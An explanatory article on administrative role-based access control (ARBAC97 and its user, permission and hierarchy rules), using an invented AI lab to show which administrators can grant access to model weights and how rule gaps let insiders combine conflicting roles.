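# Administrative role-based access control and who may grant access to model weights

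## Roles, administrators and access to model weights

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method of deciding what each user of a computer system may do. An organisation defines roles that correspond to job functions, attaches permissions to those roles and assigns people to them, instead of giving permissions to each person individually. A doctor who joins a hospital, for example, receives the physician role and its permissions. Multi-user systems of the 1970s already worked in roughly this way. The *RBAC Library*, a reading list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and D. Richard Kuhn.

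Under RBAC, whoever assigns people to roles indirectly controls their permissions. An administrator who has no right to open a file may still be able to give that right to a colleague. Administrative RBAC sets limits on such administrators. These limits matter to companies that develop AI because identity systems of this kind control access to model weights, the files that hold a trained model. The OpenAI job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* lists model weights first among the things that the company's access management protects.

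### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out the model that underlies ARBAC97, a later set of rules for administrators. It defines a user as a human being, but adds that the concept extends to intelligent autonomous agents such as robots. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) summarises the 1996 model and defines a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent", so the theory already covers software that acts under its own account.

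A role is a job function or title, together with its authority and responsibility. A permission is approval to use one or more objects in a particular way. It can be as narrow as reading one file or as broad as reading every file in a department. A session is a period in which a user activates some of their roles.

Write U for the set of users, R for the roles and P for the permissions. Two relations tie them together:

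UA ⊆ U × R (user assignment)

PA ⊆ P × R (permission assignment)

UA is a list of pairs, each of which puts one user in one role, and PA does the same for permissions. A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users. A session s belongs to a single user throughout, and its active roles, roles(s), must be among those that UA gives that user. The permissions available in the session are the union of those attached to its active roles:

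permissions(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r in roles(s)

In this basic model, people get permissions only through roles. Giving someone a new permission therefore means adding a pair to UA, or adding a pair to PA for a role the person already holds.

Assigning permissions through roles saves work. Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn pointed out in *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet* (1999) that if n people do a job that needs m permissions, direct assignment takes n × m links and a role takes n + m. Thirty researchers who need the same twelve permissions require 360 links without a role and 42 with one. When a researcher changes jobs, an administrator replaces one link instead of searching every server for leftover rights.

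Roles also make review easier, provided they are true roles. Sandhu (1998), in *Role-based Access Control*, says that a true role's members and permissions are about equally easy to find, and that only a few people control either. Many products that claim to be role-based fail this test. Sandhu contrasts true roles with Unix groups. Two files list a group's members, but finding its permissions generally means searching the whole file system, because permissions are attached to individual files and the owner of any part of the file tree can change them there.

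Sessions support the principle of least privilege, under which people have only the permissions their current task requires. A member of a powerful role can leave it switched off during routine work. In the basic model, the user alone makes that choice, so sessions guard against accidents but not against deliberate misuse by a member.

### Inheritance and mutual exclusion

An organisation can arrange its roles in a hierarchy. If role x is senior to role y, written x ≥ y, members of x have all the permissions of y as well as those of x. In the hospital, a primary-care physician inherits from physician, and physician inherits from health-care provider. The hierarchy is a partial order, which means that every role counts as inheriting from itself, inheritance passes down a chain, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other.

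Through role inheritance, people can get more access than anyone intended. A project supervisor whose role sits above that of the test engineers can see all of the engineers' unfinished work. Sandhu and colleagues addressed this in 1996 with private roles. The engineers get a second role that holds the sensitive permissions. This role inherits the ordinary engineer role's permissions, but no role sits above it to inherit its own. An AI developer that places a head of research above every research role has the same problem with model weights, because the head inherits access that nobody explicitly granted.

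The model also allows constraints, which forbid certain configurations. The most common is mutual exclusion, which bars a user from holding two particular roles. A company usually won't let one person be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, because that person could order from a fake supplier and then pay the bill. This is a form of separation of duty, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues distinguish a static version, in which a bank teller may never also be an auditor, from a dynamic one, in which a person may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor but may not act in both roles at once. Other constraints cap the number of members in a role or require a user to hold one role before receiving another.

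Role hierarchies can conflict with rules that make roles mutually exclusive. If the test engineer and programmer roles exclude each other, a supervisor who inherits from both breaks the rule. The 1996 model lets the organisation decide whether to allow this. The NIST model of Ferraiolo and colleagues forbids it. As a result, once any two roles exclude each other, no role with members can contain all the others, so the system can have no superuser.

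Constraints on role membership apply to user identifiers rather than people. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that rules making roles mutually exclusive or capping their membership fail if one person has two identifiers. Anyone who controls a service account, an identity that software uses, is in nearly the same position, because they can hold one of two exclusive roles while the account holds the other.

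### Why administration is a separate problem

The 1996 paper assumes at first that a single security officer makes every change to users, roles and permissions. Under that assumption, constraints are mostly a convenience, since a careful officer could get the same result without them. But a large organisation may have hundreds or thousands of roles and tens or hundreds of thousands of users, and Sandhu and colleagues concluded in the ARBAC97 paper that a small central team cannot realistically manage them. Smaller companies have a milder version of this problem, because the security office seldom knows who has just joined a team. Senior officers therefore have to delegate power, and they use constraints to hold junior officers to a common policy.

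The 1996 model uses roles to manage roles. Members of an administrative role may change who holds other roles, or what those roles permit. The model assigns ordinary permissions only to ordinary roles, and administrative permissions only to administrative roles. Mainframe systems had long had a similar separation, with an operator who could use every resource but not change permissions, and a security officer who could change permissions but not use resources. If an organisation also bars anyone from holding both kinds of role, its administrators manage access that they cannot use themselves. They can still give that access to an accomplice, and it takes some analysis to work out how much access insiders could gain this way.

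Somebody must also manage the administrative roles. Sandhu and colleagues left this to a chief security officer, a fully trusted administrator who may change anything, including the administrative rules. One could instead add more layers of administrators, each managing the one below, but they thought even a second layer unnecessary.

Below that officer, administrative work divides naturally into managing who belongs to a role and managing what the role permits. A NIST study of 28 organisations, cited in the 1996 paper, found that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. It also found that organisations wanted administrators who could add and remove members without being able to create roles or change their permissions. In a bank, for example, the people who run the application can decide that tellers may credit and debit accounts, while the personnel department decides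 who is a teller.

Many systems offered no such division. In the usual arrangement, as Sandhu and colleagues describe it in the ARBAC97 paper, a junior security officer is given control over certain roles, say A, B and C, and in effect owns them. The officer can add any user to these roles, remove members, and attach or remove permissions. The officer can also make A junior to any other role, as long as no loop results. Suppose that A lets its members read the payroll, and the officer places it beneath the role that every employee holds. Every employee can then read the payroll, though the officer has added no one to A directly.

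If administrative power is undivided, an organisation that appoints someone only to process new arrivals also lets that person set policy. ARBAC97 separates the two powers, and its can_assign relation limits which users an administrator may add to which roles.

### What weight access means in practice

Weights are the parameters that a model learns in training, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. The largest models' weights fill terabytes, according to RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security for AI developers. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Weights suit access control better than many secrets. A company can keep them on a few secured servers, as RAND observed in a later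 report, whereas insights about algorithms also leak through documents and conversation.

Weight access is any permission that lets its holder read or copy the weight files. The simplest form is permission to read the storage that holds the checkpoints. RAND's second security level also calls for strong encryption, with the keys kept in a key management system, so a stolen copy is useless to anyone who cannot use the decryption key. Permission to use that key is therefore also a form of weight access, although its holder still needs to obtain the encrypted file.

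Access through a service account is the easiest kind to miss. Training jobs and the servers that answer customers' queries have to load the weights, and they typically do so under their own accounts. A person who can log in to one of these accounts, or run code of their choice under it, may be able to read whatever the account can read. A list of people with direct read permission would not include that person.

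RAND defines sensitive interactions even more broadly, covering direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Role assignments fit the last category fairly well. If they count, an identity administrator's daily work of managing accounts, groups and role assignments is sensitive even if the administrator never opens a checkpoint.

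Few people need to read the weight files. At RAND's third security level, the first that aims to stop insiders, even authorised users would work through interfaces that make copying hard. One example is a server that runs any code a researcher uploads but releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so extracting a terabyte would take about 285 years. A compressed copy would take less time, and RAND advises a wide margin. RAND suggests limiting this kind of access to 100 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20.

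The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first standard for the highest of the levels, which concerns attacks by the most capable states. Even if access is limited to 20 people, someone must still decide who they are.

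### The example lab

This example follows five people at an invented AI lab with four ordinary roles. Staff is for employees in general, and Research is for researchers. Members of WeightRead may read checkpoints. Members of Audit read the access logs and certify them. The lab has no role hierarchy, so members of Research don't inherit WeightRead's permissions, and they can join WeightRead only by direct assignment.

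| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Ana | Holds the administrative role PeopleAdmin |
| Ben | Holds the administrative role TeamAdmin |
| Cleo | Holds the administrative role WeightAdmin |
| Sofia | Chief security officer |
| Dan | New hire with no roles |

An administrative role carries only the powers that the lab's rules attach to it, so WeightAdmin does not necessarily govern WeightRead. In the notation of the 1996 model, Dan enters WeightRead when someone adds the pair (Dan, WeightRead) to UA. Sofia can do this because a chief security officer may change anything. If the lab delegated in the ownership style, the owner of WeightRead could also do it, on Dan's first day and without asking anyone. If the lab instead limits each administrator to certain roles and certain users, it has to work out from its rules which of Ana, Ben and Cleo can add Dan to WeightRead.

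## Rules for assigning people to roles in ARBAC97

ARBAC97 splits role administration into three parts. URA97, short for user-role assignment '97, covers adding people to roles and removing them. PRA97 covers the permissions of roles, and RRA97 covers their place in the hierarchy. Sandhu and Bhamidipati (1999), in *Role-based administration of user-role assignment*, expected organisations to delegate user assignment before any other administrative task, because managers already decide who does which job. They argued that a manager who can give someone a task shouldn't have to ask somebody else to add that person to the matching roles.

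URA97 replaces role owners with two sets of rules: can_assign, which determines who may add which people to which roles, and can_revoke, which determines who may remove them. Being able to add members to a role gives an administrator no power over its permissions. The rules apply only to ordinary roles, so nobody can use them to make a colleague an administrator. Li and Mao note in *Administration in Role-Based Access Control* that changing the rules themselves is still up to the top security officer.

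### Prerequisite conditions and can_assign

Each can_assign rule has three parts:

can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R

In ARBAC97, the rule can_assign(a, c, S) lets a member of administrative role a add a user who meets condition c to any ordinary role in the set S. The condition is built from ordinary roles. Members of administrative roles senior to a may use the rule too.

The condition c is a prerequisite condition, a test on the roles that the user already holds or lacks. It combines role names with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Because members of a senior role count as members of the roles below it, the test has to look upwards in the hierarchy:

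x is true for user u if (u, x′) ∈ UA for some x′ ≥ x

¬x is true for user u if (u, x′) ∉ UA for every x′ ≥ x

A condition can also be simply "true", which everyone meets. If it consists of a single role, that role is a prerequisite role.

*Attribute Based Administration of Role Based Access Control* (Ninglekhu and Krishnan, 2017) gives an example with six roles in a chain, x1 being the most senior. An administrator may add a user to x4 or x5 if the user meets x1 ∧ x2, and to x6 if the user meets ¬x1 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3). Someone who holds x1 and x2 qualifies for x4 and x5 but not for x6, because the condition for x6 requires the user to lack at least one of those two roles. Someone who holds only x3 and x4 doesn't meet the condition for x4 and x5, but qualifies for x6 because they lack x1.

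The condition ¬x requires that a user hold no role at or above x, which is easy to misstate. When Ninglekhu and Krishnan restate their example in terms of user attributes, the negated test requires only that the user lack at least one of those roles, so a member of x2 passes the test "not x2" if they don't also hold x1. The same mistake in a rule meant to keep auditors away from model weights could let an auditor through.

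### What each security officer may do

The ARBAC97 paper illustrates the rules with an engineering department. All employees belong to role E, and everyone in the department belongs to ED. The director's role, DIR, is at the top. Two projects have roles between ED and DIR. In project 1, the engineer role E1 is below two specialist roles, PE1 for production engineers and QE1 for quality engineers, and neither specialist role is senior to the other. The project lead role, PL1, is senior to both. Project 2 has the same structure, with roles E2, PE2, QE2 and PL2.

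Four administrative roles govern the department. PSO1 and PSO2 are the project security officers, DSO is the department security officer above them, and SSO is the senior security officer at the top.

The rules name the roles that an officer may fill by a role range, which gives the lower and upper ends of a stretch of the hierarchy. A square bracket includes the end and a round bracket leaves it out. With the junior end first, as in the paper's tables:

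[E1, PL1) = { r : E1 ≤ r < PL1 } = { E1, PE1, QE1 }

| Administrative role | Prerequisite role | Role range | Roles in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO1 | ED | [E1, PL1) | E1, PE1, QE1 |
| PSO2 | ED | [E2, PL2) | E2, PE2, QE2 |
| DSO | ED | (ED, DIR) | All eight project roles |
| SSO | E | [ED, ED] | ED |
| SSO | ED | (ED, DIR] | All eight project roles and DIR |

Suppose Alice is in PSO1 and Bob is in ED. Alice can add Bob to E1, PE1 or QE1, but she can't make him project lead. If she adds him to PE1, he inherits the permissions of E1, so she needn't add him to both. She can't assign Charlie to any role, because he isn't in ED. The department officer can make the same assignments in both projects and can also appoint the project leads. Only the senior officer can bring an employee into the department or appoint a director, and must put a person in ED before assigning them a higher role.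 This requirement is a weak check, because the same officer can take both steps in a row.

Sandhu and colleagues preferred ranges to lists of individual roles because ranges adapt as the hierarchy grows. If the department starts a third project, PL3 falls between ED and DIR, so the department officer can assign people to it at once. With a list, someone would first have to add PL3 to the officer's rule. A list can also make the department officer dependent on the project officers' rules. If the department officer's own list contains only PL1 and PL2, removing PE1 and QE1 from PSO1's list also stops the department officer from assigning people to those roles.

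A range automatically includes any new role placed inside it, which is a hazard for sensitive roles. If someone creates a role that can read model weights and places it between ED and DIR, the department officer can assign people to it even though nobody has changed can_assign. Sandhu and colleagues warned that changes to the hierarchy could drastically change a range's meaning. A lab can avoid this by giving each sensitive role its own range, with that role at both ends.

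### Rules for the example lab

The example lab has four can_assign rules.

| Rule | Administrative role | Prerequisite condition | Role range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | PeopleAdmin | true | [Staff, Staff] |
| R2 | TeamAdmin | Staff | [Research, Research] |
| R3 | WeightAdmin | Research ∧ ¬Audit | [WeightRead, WeightRead] |
| R4 | PeopleAdmin | Staff | [Audit, Audit] |

R1 lets PeopleAdmin add anyone to Staff, and R2 lets TeamAdmin add members of Staff to Research. R3 lets WeightAdmin add members of Research to WeightRead if they are not in Audit. R4 lets PeopleAdmin add members of Staff to Audit. Sandhu and colleagues expected a newly assigned role to usually be senior to the prerequisite role but didn't require it, so rules like these work in a lab without a role hierarchy.

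Apart from Sofia, only Cleo can add Dan to WeightRead, and she can't do it until Ana has put him in Staff and Ben has put him in Research. This is already stricter than ownership. The prerequisites work somewhat like approvals from Ana and Ben, although neither was necessarily thinking about weights. For example, Ben may have put Dan in Research months earlier so that Dan could join a project.

Sandhu and Bhamidipati built URA97 on an Oracle database to show how a real system could apply such rules. An administrator runs a procedure and names the user, the new role and the administrative role they are relying on. The procedure checks that the administrator holds that administrative role, then looks for a can_assign rule that covers the new role and whose condition the user meets. The database stores the roles a condition requires and those it forbids in separate tables, so a forbidden role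 can't be mistaken for a required one.

Administrators in this system need permission to run the procedure but have no direct right to grant roles. The procedure also logs every attempt to add or remove someone, including failed ones. But the database administrator owns the rules, the procedures and the log. A lab that built URA97 this way would have to trust its database administrator, even one with no administrative role, about as much as it trusts Sofia.

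### Removing people from roles

Rules for removal are simpler:

can_revoke ⊆ AR × 2^R

The rule can_revoke(a, S) lets members of a, or of a more senior administrative role, remove any user from any role in S. It has no prerequisite condition. In the engineering department, the project officers and the department officer may each remove people from the roles they may assign people to. The senior officer may remove people from any role in the range from ED to DIR, inclusive. The model doesn't require the power to remove people to match the power to add them, so an administrator who can add people to a role may be unable to remove them. Rules R1 to R4 only cover adding people, so until the lab writes some can_revoke rules, only Sofia can remove people from roles.

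Sandhu and colleagues considered adding conditions to can_revoke. An engineering officer could then be allowed to remove a person from sales roles once that person had joined engineering. But if the sales officer could also remove people from engineering roles once they had joined sales, the outcome could depend on which officer acted first. Sandhu and colleagues left conditions out because they had neither theory nor experience to show that they were useful.

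Role hierarchies complicate removing a user from a role. A user is an explicit member of a role if UA contains the pair (user, role), and an implicit member if they hold a more senior role. Weak revocation deletes only the explicit membership. Strong revocation removes the user from the role and from every role above it.

In the paper's example, Alice, whose only administrative role is PSO1, tries to remove four people from E1. Each person in the table explicitly holds all of the listed roles.

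| Person | Roles held | Weak revocation from E1 | Strong revocation from E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | E1, PE1 | Loses E1 but keeps its permissions through PE1 | Loses E1 and PE1 |
| Cathy | E1, PE1, QE1 | Loses E1 but keeps its permissions through PE1 and QE1 | Loses E1, PE1 and QE1 |
| Dave | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1 | Loses E1 but keeps its permissions through the other three | No change |
| Eve | E1, PE1, QE1, PL1, DIR | Loses E1 but keeps its permissions through the other four | No change |

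Weak revocation changes nobody's access here, because all four people still inherit the permissions of E1. If Cathy had held only PE1 and QE1, there would have been no explicit membership in E1 to delete.

Strong revocation is carried out as a set of weak revocations. The system finds every role at or above E1 that the person holds explicitly, and tries to remove them from each. If Alice lacks the authority for any one of these removals, none takes effect. She has no authority over PL1, so Dave keeps all his roles. A department officer could remove Dave, and only the senior officer could remove Eve. ARBAC97 also allows a version that carries out the permitted removals and skips the rest, but Dave would still have the same permissions, since PL1 inherits those of every role he would lose.

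Junior administrators are therefore least able to cut off the people with the most access. In a lab with a role hierarchy, the kind of revocation the software performs also matters. If a head of research holds a role senior to WeightRead, an administrator who weakly revokes WeightRead may believe that the head can no longer read the weights, but the head still can through the senior role. The example lab has no hierarchy, so the two kinds of revocation have the same effect there.

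### Grants by administrators who have left

If Alice adds Bob to a role and later loses her administrative role, Bob stays in the role she gave him. Sandhu and colleagues chose this deliberately. In older systems where owners grant permissions at their discretion, the source of a grant matters. If Alice and Charlie have both given Bob a permission and Alice withdraws hers, Bob should keep it because of Charlie's grant. But if Charlie got the permission from Alice, perhaps Bob should lose it. Many papers deal with such cases.

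URA97 avoids the problem by treating membership as the organisation's decision. Alice added Bob because his job required it, and a change in her job doesn't change his. Her successor takes over her responsibilities, and any administrator with an applicable can_revoke rule can remove Bob, whoever added him. One removal is enough even if two administrators granted the same membership.

This suits ordinary staff turnover, where undoing every grant a departing administrator made would cut people off from their work, but it suits misconduct much less well. If Sofia dismisses Cleo for handing out weight access improperly, everyone Cleo put in WeightRead can still read the weights. Sofia can't identify them from UA either, because it contains only pairs of users and roles and doesn't record who made each assignment. She would have to work from a log like the one in the Oracle system and decide case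 by case who should stay in the role.

### Conditions apply only when someone is added

URA97 checks a prerequisite condition only once, when an administrator adds the user to a role. Sandhu and colleagues call these "enabling conditions" and say they are not invariants. A user who later stops meeting the condition keeps the role.

Suppose Dan is in WeightRead when he moves to the sales team, and Sofia removes him from Research. He remains in WeightRead. R3 therefore guarantees only that Dan was a researcher when Cleo added him. It does not ensure that only researchers can read the weights, and more people outside Research would have access as people changed jobs.

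*Security Analysis and Administrative Insider Threat Assessment in Role-Based Access Control* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2005) uses a bank to show how administrators can take advantage of conditions that are checked only when a role is assigned. To become a cashier, a person must be an accountant and must not be a loan officer. To become a loan officer, they must be an employee and must not be an accountant. The administrators make Bob an employee and an accountant, and then a cashier. Next they remove him from the accountant role, which he no longer needs, and make him a loan officer. Every step follows the rules, but Bob ends up as both cashier and loan officer, a combination the bank wants to control tightly.

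The engineering department has a related problem with people who are leaving. If the senior officer weakly revokes Bob from ED while he is still in PE1, Bob can finish his work there. But because PE1 is senior to ED, he is still an implicit member of ED and still meets the prerequisite for other project roles, so a project officer could keep assigning him new ones. Sandhu and colleagues suggest creating a role called EF, for "engineering frozen", and adding the condition ¬EF to every rule that assigns engineering roles. Putting Bob in EF then blocks all new engineering assignments without removing his existing ones. An AI developer could freeze departing researchers in the same way, but would still have to remove them from WeightRead separately.

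### Exclusion that binds only some administrators

Prerequisite conditions can stop a user from holding two conflicting roles at once, but only where the administrators' rules include a check for the conflict. The ARBAC97 paper shows this with a second version of the project officers' rules. The rules for PSO1 are below, and those for PSO2 have the same form.

| Role that PSO1 may fill | Roles the person must hold | Roles the person must lack |
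|---|---|---|
| E1 | ED | None |
| PE1 | ED | QE1 |
| QE1 | ED | PE1 |
| PL1 | Both PE1 and QE1 | None |

Alice can now make a member of the department a production engineer or a quality engineer, but not both, because assigning either role makes the condition for the other fail. The department officer's rule still requires only membership of ED, so that officer can put Bob in both roles. Alice can then use her last rule to make Bob project lead. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that mutual exclusion is relative in URA97, because PE1 and QE1 exclude each other for Alice but not for the officers above her.

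The difference makes sense in this example because it reserves the unusual combination for someone more senior, but it is a risk for weight access. A lab could write "not Audit" into the rule for the administrator who handles daily requests, then find that a more senior administrator has a general rule without that condition.

### How Dan joins both WeightRead and Audit

The example lab has this weakness even though none of its administrative roles is senior to another. Members of Audit certify the access logs, so they shouldn't be able to read the weights themselves. R3 includes ¬Audit for this reason. R4 has no matching test for WeightRead. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the administrators act:

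| Step | Administrator and rule | Condition | Dan's roles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, R1 | None | Staff |
| 2 | Ben, R2 | In Staff: yes | Staff, Research |
| 3 | Cleo, R3 | In Research: yes; outside Audit: yes | Staff, Research, WeightRead |
| 4 | Ana, R4 | In Staff: yes | Staff, Research, WeightRead, Audit |

Dan can now read the checkpoints and certify the record of who read them. If Ana had used R4 before Cleo used R3, Cleo's attempt would have failed, because Dan would already have been in Audit. Everyone in the table may have acted in good faith. Ana may not have known that Dan had weight access, and her rule did not require her to check.

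One repair is to change the condition in R4 to Staff ∧ ¬WeightRead. Whichever role Dan joined first would then keep him out of the other. But the lab would have to include the same test in every rule it wrote later. If it gave Ben an emergency power to appoint auditors and left out ¬WeightRead, Dan could again hold both roles.

A standing exclusion constraint is safer. It is a separate rule that the system enforces at every assignment, whichever administrator makes it. Sandhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that an assignment succeeds only if can_assign authorises it and it satisfies all such constraints. Jha and colleagues write the constraints in this form:

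smer⟨{r1, …, rm}, t⟩

An smer constraint forbids any user from being a member of t or more of its m roles. The lab needs smer⟨{WeightRead, Audit}, 2⟩. At step 4, Ana's assignment would fail because it would give Dan both roles. The constraint makes ¬Audit in R3 unnecessary. It would also apply to any rule the lab added later, although Sofia could still repeal the constraint.

The constraint blocks new assignments but doesn't remove anyone from a role, so if the lab introduced it after step 4, Dan would keep both roles until somebody revoked one. It also applies only to roles that a person holds at the same time. Dan could read the weights in March, leave WeightRead, join Audit in April and certify the March logs. To prevent that, the lab would need a rule about past membership, but URA97's conditions refer only to current roles.

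### Administrators who assign themselves

Jha and colleagues define exactly when an assignment succeeds in URA97. An administrator u_a can add a user u_t to a role r if u_t is not already an explicit member of r, if some can_assign rule covers u_a, r and the roles u_t currently holds, and if the result satisfies every standing constraint. None of these conditions requires u_a and u_t to be different people.

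An administrator can therefore use a rule on themselves, unless the organisation bars administrators from holding ordinary roles. Ana can put herself in Staff under R1 and then in Audit under R4, without help. She would then be certifying access by people she had admitted to the lab. If Cleo is a researcher as well as an administrator, which is plausible in a small company, R3 lets her add herself to WeightRead. If she isn't, Ben has to put her in Research first.

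Some systems deliberately let users assign themselves roles. Bhamidipati, who helped develop URA97, later designed a framework that allowed this, subject to set criteria for assigning, using and revoking roles. Self-assignment saves administrators work on routine requests. Few people need access to model weights, so it saves little work there, and one bad assignment could do great harm.

A lab can block the simplest cases with the constraints it already has. The bank that Jha and colleagues describe bars anyone from holding two of its three administrative roles. Similarly, smer⟨{WeightAdmin, WeightRead}, 2⟩ would stop Cleo from adding herself to WeightRead more reliably than a policy forbidding it. A general ban on approving one's own requests would also cover other roles. However, Cleo could still add a colleague or a service account she controls, provided the account was in Research. R1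 lets Ana put "anyone" in Staff, and the model's definition of a user includes software.

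## Rules for changing a role's permissions and position in ARBAC97

Rules R1 to R4 only limit who may join a role. An administrator can also give people access without assigning them a new role, either by adding a permission to a role they already hold or by placing that role above another in the hierarchy. In ARBAC97, PRA97 governs the first change and RRA97 governs the second.

### Attaching permissions to roles

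PRA97 has two sets of rules, built like those for users:

can_assignp ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R

can_revokep ⊆ AR × 2^R

The rule can_assignp(a, c, S) lets members of administrative role a attach a permission that meets condition c to any role in S. The rule can_revokep(a, S) lets them detach any permission from any role in S. Sandhu and colleagues call PRA97 the dual of URA97, because a role brings users and permissions together and treats the two alike. The condition now tests which roles have the permission. Since a role inherits from the roles below it, the test looks down the hierarchy instead of up:

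x is true for permission p if (p, x′) ∈ PA for some x′ ≤ x

¬x is true for p if (p, x′) ∉ PA for every x′ ≤ x

The rules below are for the engineering department's officer and the project 1 officer. The project 2 officer (PSO2) has matching rules for project 2.

| Administrative role | Role that must have the permission | Role that must lack it | Role that may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO | DIR | None | PL1 or PL2 |
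| PSO1 | PL1 | QE1 | PE1 |
| PSO1 | PL1 | PE1 | QE1 |

Sandhu and Bhamidipati (1998), in *An Oracle Implementation of the PRA97 Model for Permission-Role Assignment*, give the example of a project lead role, PL1, that has permission to back up any table in a database. Alice, a member of PSO1, can assign this permission to PE1 or QE1, but not to both. Under such rules, permissions move down the hierarchy from the director to the project leads and then to the engineers, while people usually move up. ARBAC02, a later revision, was designed to prevent some unwanted flows of this kind.

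The condition DIR is easy to meet because the director inherits every permission held by any role in the department. For example, the department officer could give the lead of project 1 a permission that only project 2's quality engineers have. Conditions in PRA97 are easy to meet when they name a very senior role, whereas in URA97 this is true of very junior roles.

Revocation also runs in the opposite direction:

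| | Users (URA97) | Permissions (PRA97) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong revocation from role x also covers | Every role senior to x | Every role junior to x |
| After weak revocation from x, access can survive through | A senior role that the user holds | A junior role that has the permission |

Alice can strongly revoke a permission from PE1 if no role below PE1 has been given it directly. If the all-employee role E has it too, she fails, because E is outside her range and strong revocation is all or nothing. A weak revocation would succeed, but the production engineers would still inherit the permission from E. A project officer therefore can't withdraw a permission from one project if the whole company has it. A more senior officer may withdraw a permission from too many people. If PE1 and E1 both hold a permission and the department officer strongly revokes it from PE1, E1 loses it too, and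 so do the quality engineers who inherited it from E1.

Li and Mao object to the duality itself. PRA97 requires an administrator to control the role that receives a permission. They think the administrator should also need some control over the permission, because attaching it to a role gives it away. The Oracle database requires control over the permission but not over the receiving role. As a result, anyone who may create roles can create a great many, grant them all to the role that every user holds, and push every user over the limit on active roles, so that nobody can log in. Li and Mao's own model requires authority over both the permission and the role. In an AI lab using their model, an administrator in charge of the Research role could not attach a permission to read checkpoints unless they also had authority over the checkpoints.

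### Changing the role hierarchy

RRA97 has one main set of rules:

can_modify ⊆ AR × 2^R

The rule can_modify(a, S) lets members of the administrative role a create and delete roles in S, and add or remove edges (direct links between a senior role and a junior one) between them. S must be a range without its end points. In the engineering department, PSO1 has the range (E1, PL1), so its member Alice may rearrange PE1 and QE1 but not E1 or PL1. The department officer has the range (ED, DIR). No change may create a loop in the role hierarchy.

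Changing a role's permissions can be equivalent to changing the role hierarchy. RRA97 lets developers package permissions into an "ability", such as all the permissions a bank clerk needs to open an account, which administrators can then assign to a role as a unit. Mathematically, this is the same as adding an edge to the hierarchy that places the role directly above the ability. A "group" packages users in the same way, and assigning it to a role places the group above the role.

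An administrator with can_modify can sometimes get around the limits in PRA97. For example, Alice is not allowed to assign the same permission to both PE1 (production engineers) and QE1 (quality engineers). But both roles are in her range, so she can make PE1 junior to QE1, which gives the quality engineers every permission the production engineers have.

That same edge can have effects outside the project. Sandhu and Munawer, in *The RRA97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Role Hierarchies*, add two roles to the department, and the ARBAC97 paper repeats their example. Role X is above QE1 and below DIR, but it is not connected to the project lead. Role Y is directly below PE1 and is not connected to E1. Neither is in Alice's range. At first the two are unrelated:

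Y < PE1 and QE1 < X

When Alice makes PE1 junior to QE1, they join into one chain:

Y < PE1 < QE1 < X

Members of X now have the permissions of PE1 and Y, although Alice has no authority over X or Y. If members of Y could read model weights and X were a role for outside testers, the testers could now read the weights too, even though nobody had changed the members of either role or the permissions attached to it.

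Sandhu and Munawer saw two ways to prevent this. The model could forbid Alice's edge, but then the department officer would have reduced Alice's freedom to run her own project by creating X and Y. They chose instead to stop the department officer from creating roles in those positions.

Crampton and Loizou (2002), in *Administrative Scope and Role Hierarchy Operations*, doubted that the side effect was anomalous. RRA97 allows PE1 to become junior to QE1, and they saw no difference in kind when Y becomes junior to X. They are right about inheritance, but the two cases differ in authority, because Alice was put in charge of PE1 and QE1 but not of X and Y. That difference matters a good deal for a role that can read weights.

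### Encapsulated ranges

RRA97 calls each range in can_modify an authority range and requires it to be encapsulated, which means that roles outside it connect to it only through its end points. According to the definition that Sandhu and colleagues published, (x, y) is encapsulated if, for every role r inside it and every role z outside it:

z > r if and only if z > y

z < r if and only if z < x

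Crampton and Loizou noticed that no range can satisfy this. The upper end y is itself outside the range, because the range excludes its end points. It is senior to every role inside, so the first line requires y > y, which is false. The lower end fails in the same way. Their correction allows equality:

z > r if and only if z ≥ y

z < r if and only if z ≤ x

A system that implemented the original definition exactly would reject every authority range containing a role. The intended meaning was fairly clear, though, and Li and Mao adopted the correction.

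With the correction, any outside role that is senior to one role in an encapsulated range is senior to all of them, so it already inherits everything they have. Likewise, any outside role that is junior to one is junior to all. Rearranging the roles inside therefore can't give an outside role anything new. In the example, X breaks the encapsulation of (E1, PL1) because it is above QE1 but not above PL1, and Y breaks it because it is below PE1 but not below E1.

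RRA97 also forbids authority ranges from overlapping unless one lies entirely inside the other. Crampton (2005), in *Understanding and Developing Role-Based Administrative Models*, argued that this rule is redundant because encapsulated ranges never partially overlap. A chain of five roles, a < b < c < d < e, is a counterexample. The ranges (a, d) and (b, e) both satisfy the corrected definition. The first contains b and c, and the second contains c and d, so without the rule two administrators could each have authority over c.

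### Rules for creating roles and changing edges

To keep ranges encapsulated, RRA97 restricts where a new role may go. The person creating the role must name one role directly above it and one directly below, and these two must form a create range. Two roles form a create range if they have the same smallest authority range, or if one is an end point of the other's. Alice can create a role between PE1 and PL1, because PL1 is an end point of (E1, PL1), the smallest authority range that contains PE1.

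The department officer can't create X because it would have to go between QE1 and DIR, and DIR is neither in an authority range nor an end point of QE1's smallest authority range. The officer can't create Y either, because it would have no role below it, and only the chief security officer may create a role that lacks a parent or a child. Alice may still add her edge from PE1 to QE1, and without X and Y it does no harm outside her range.

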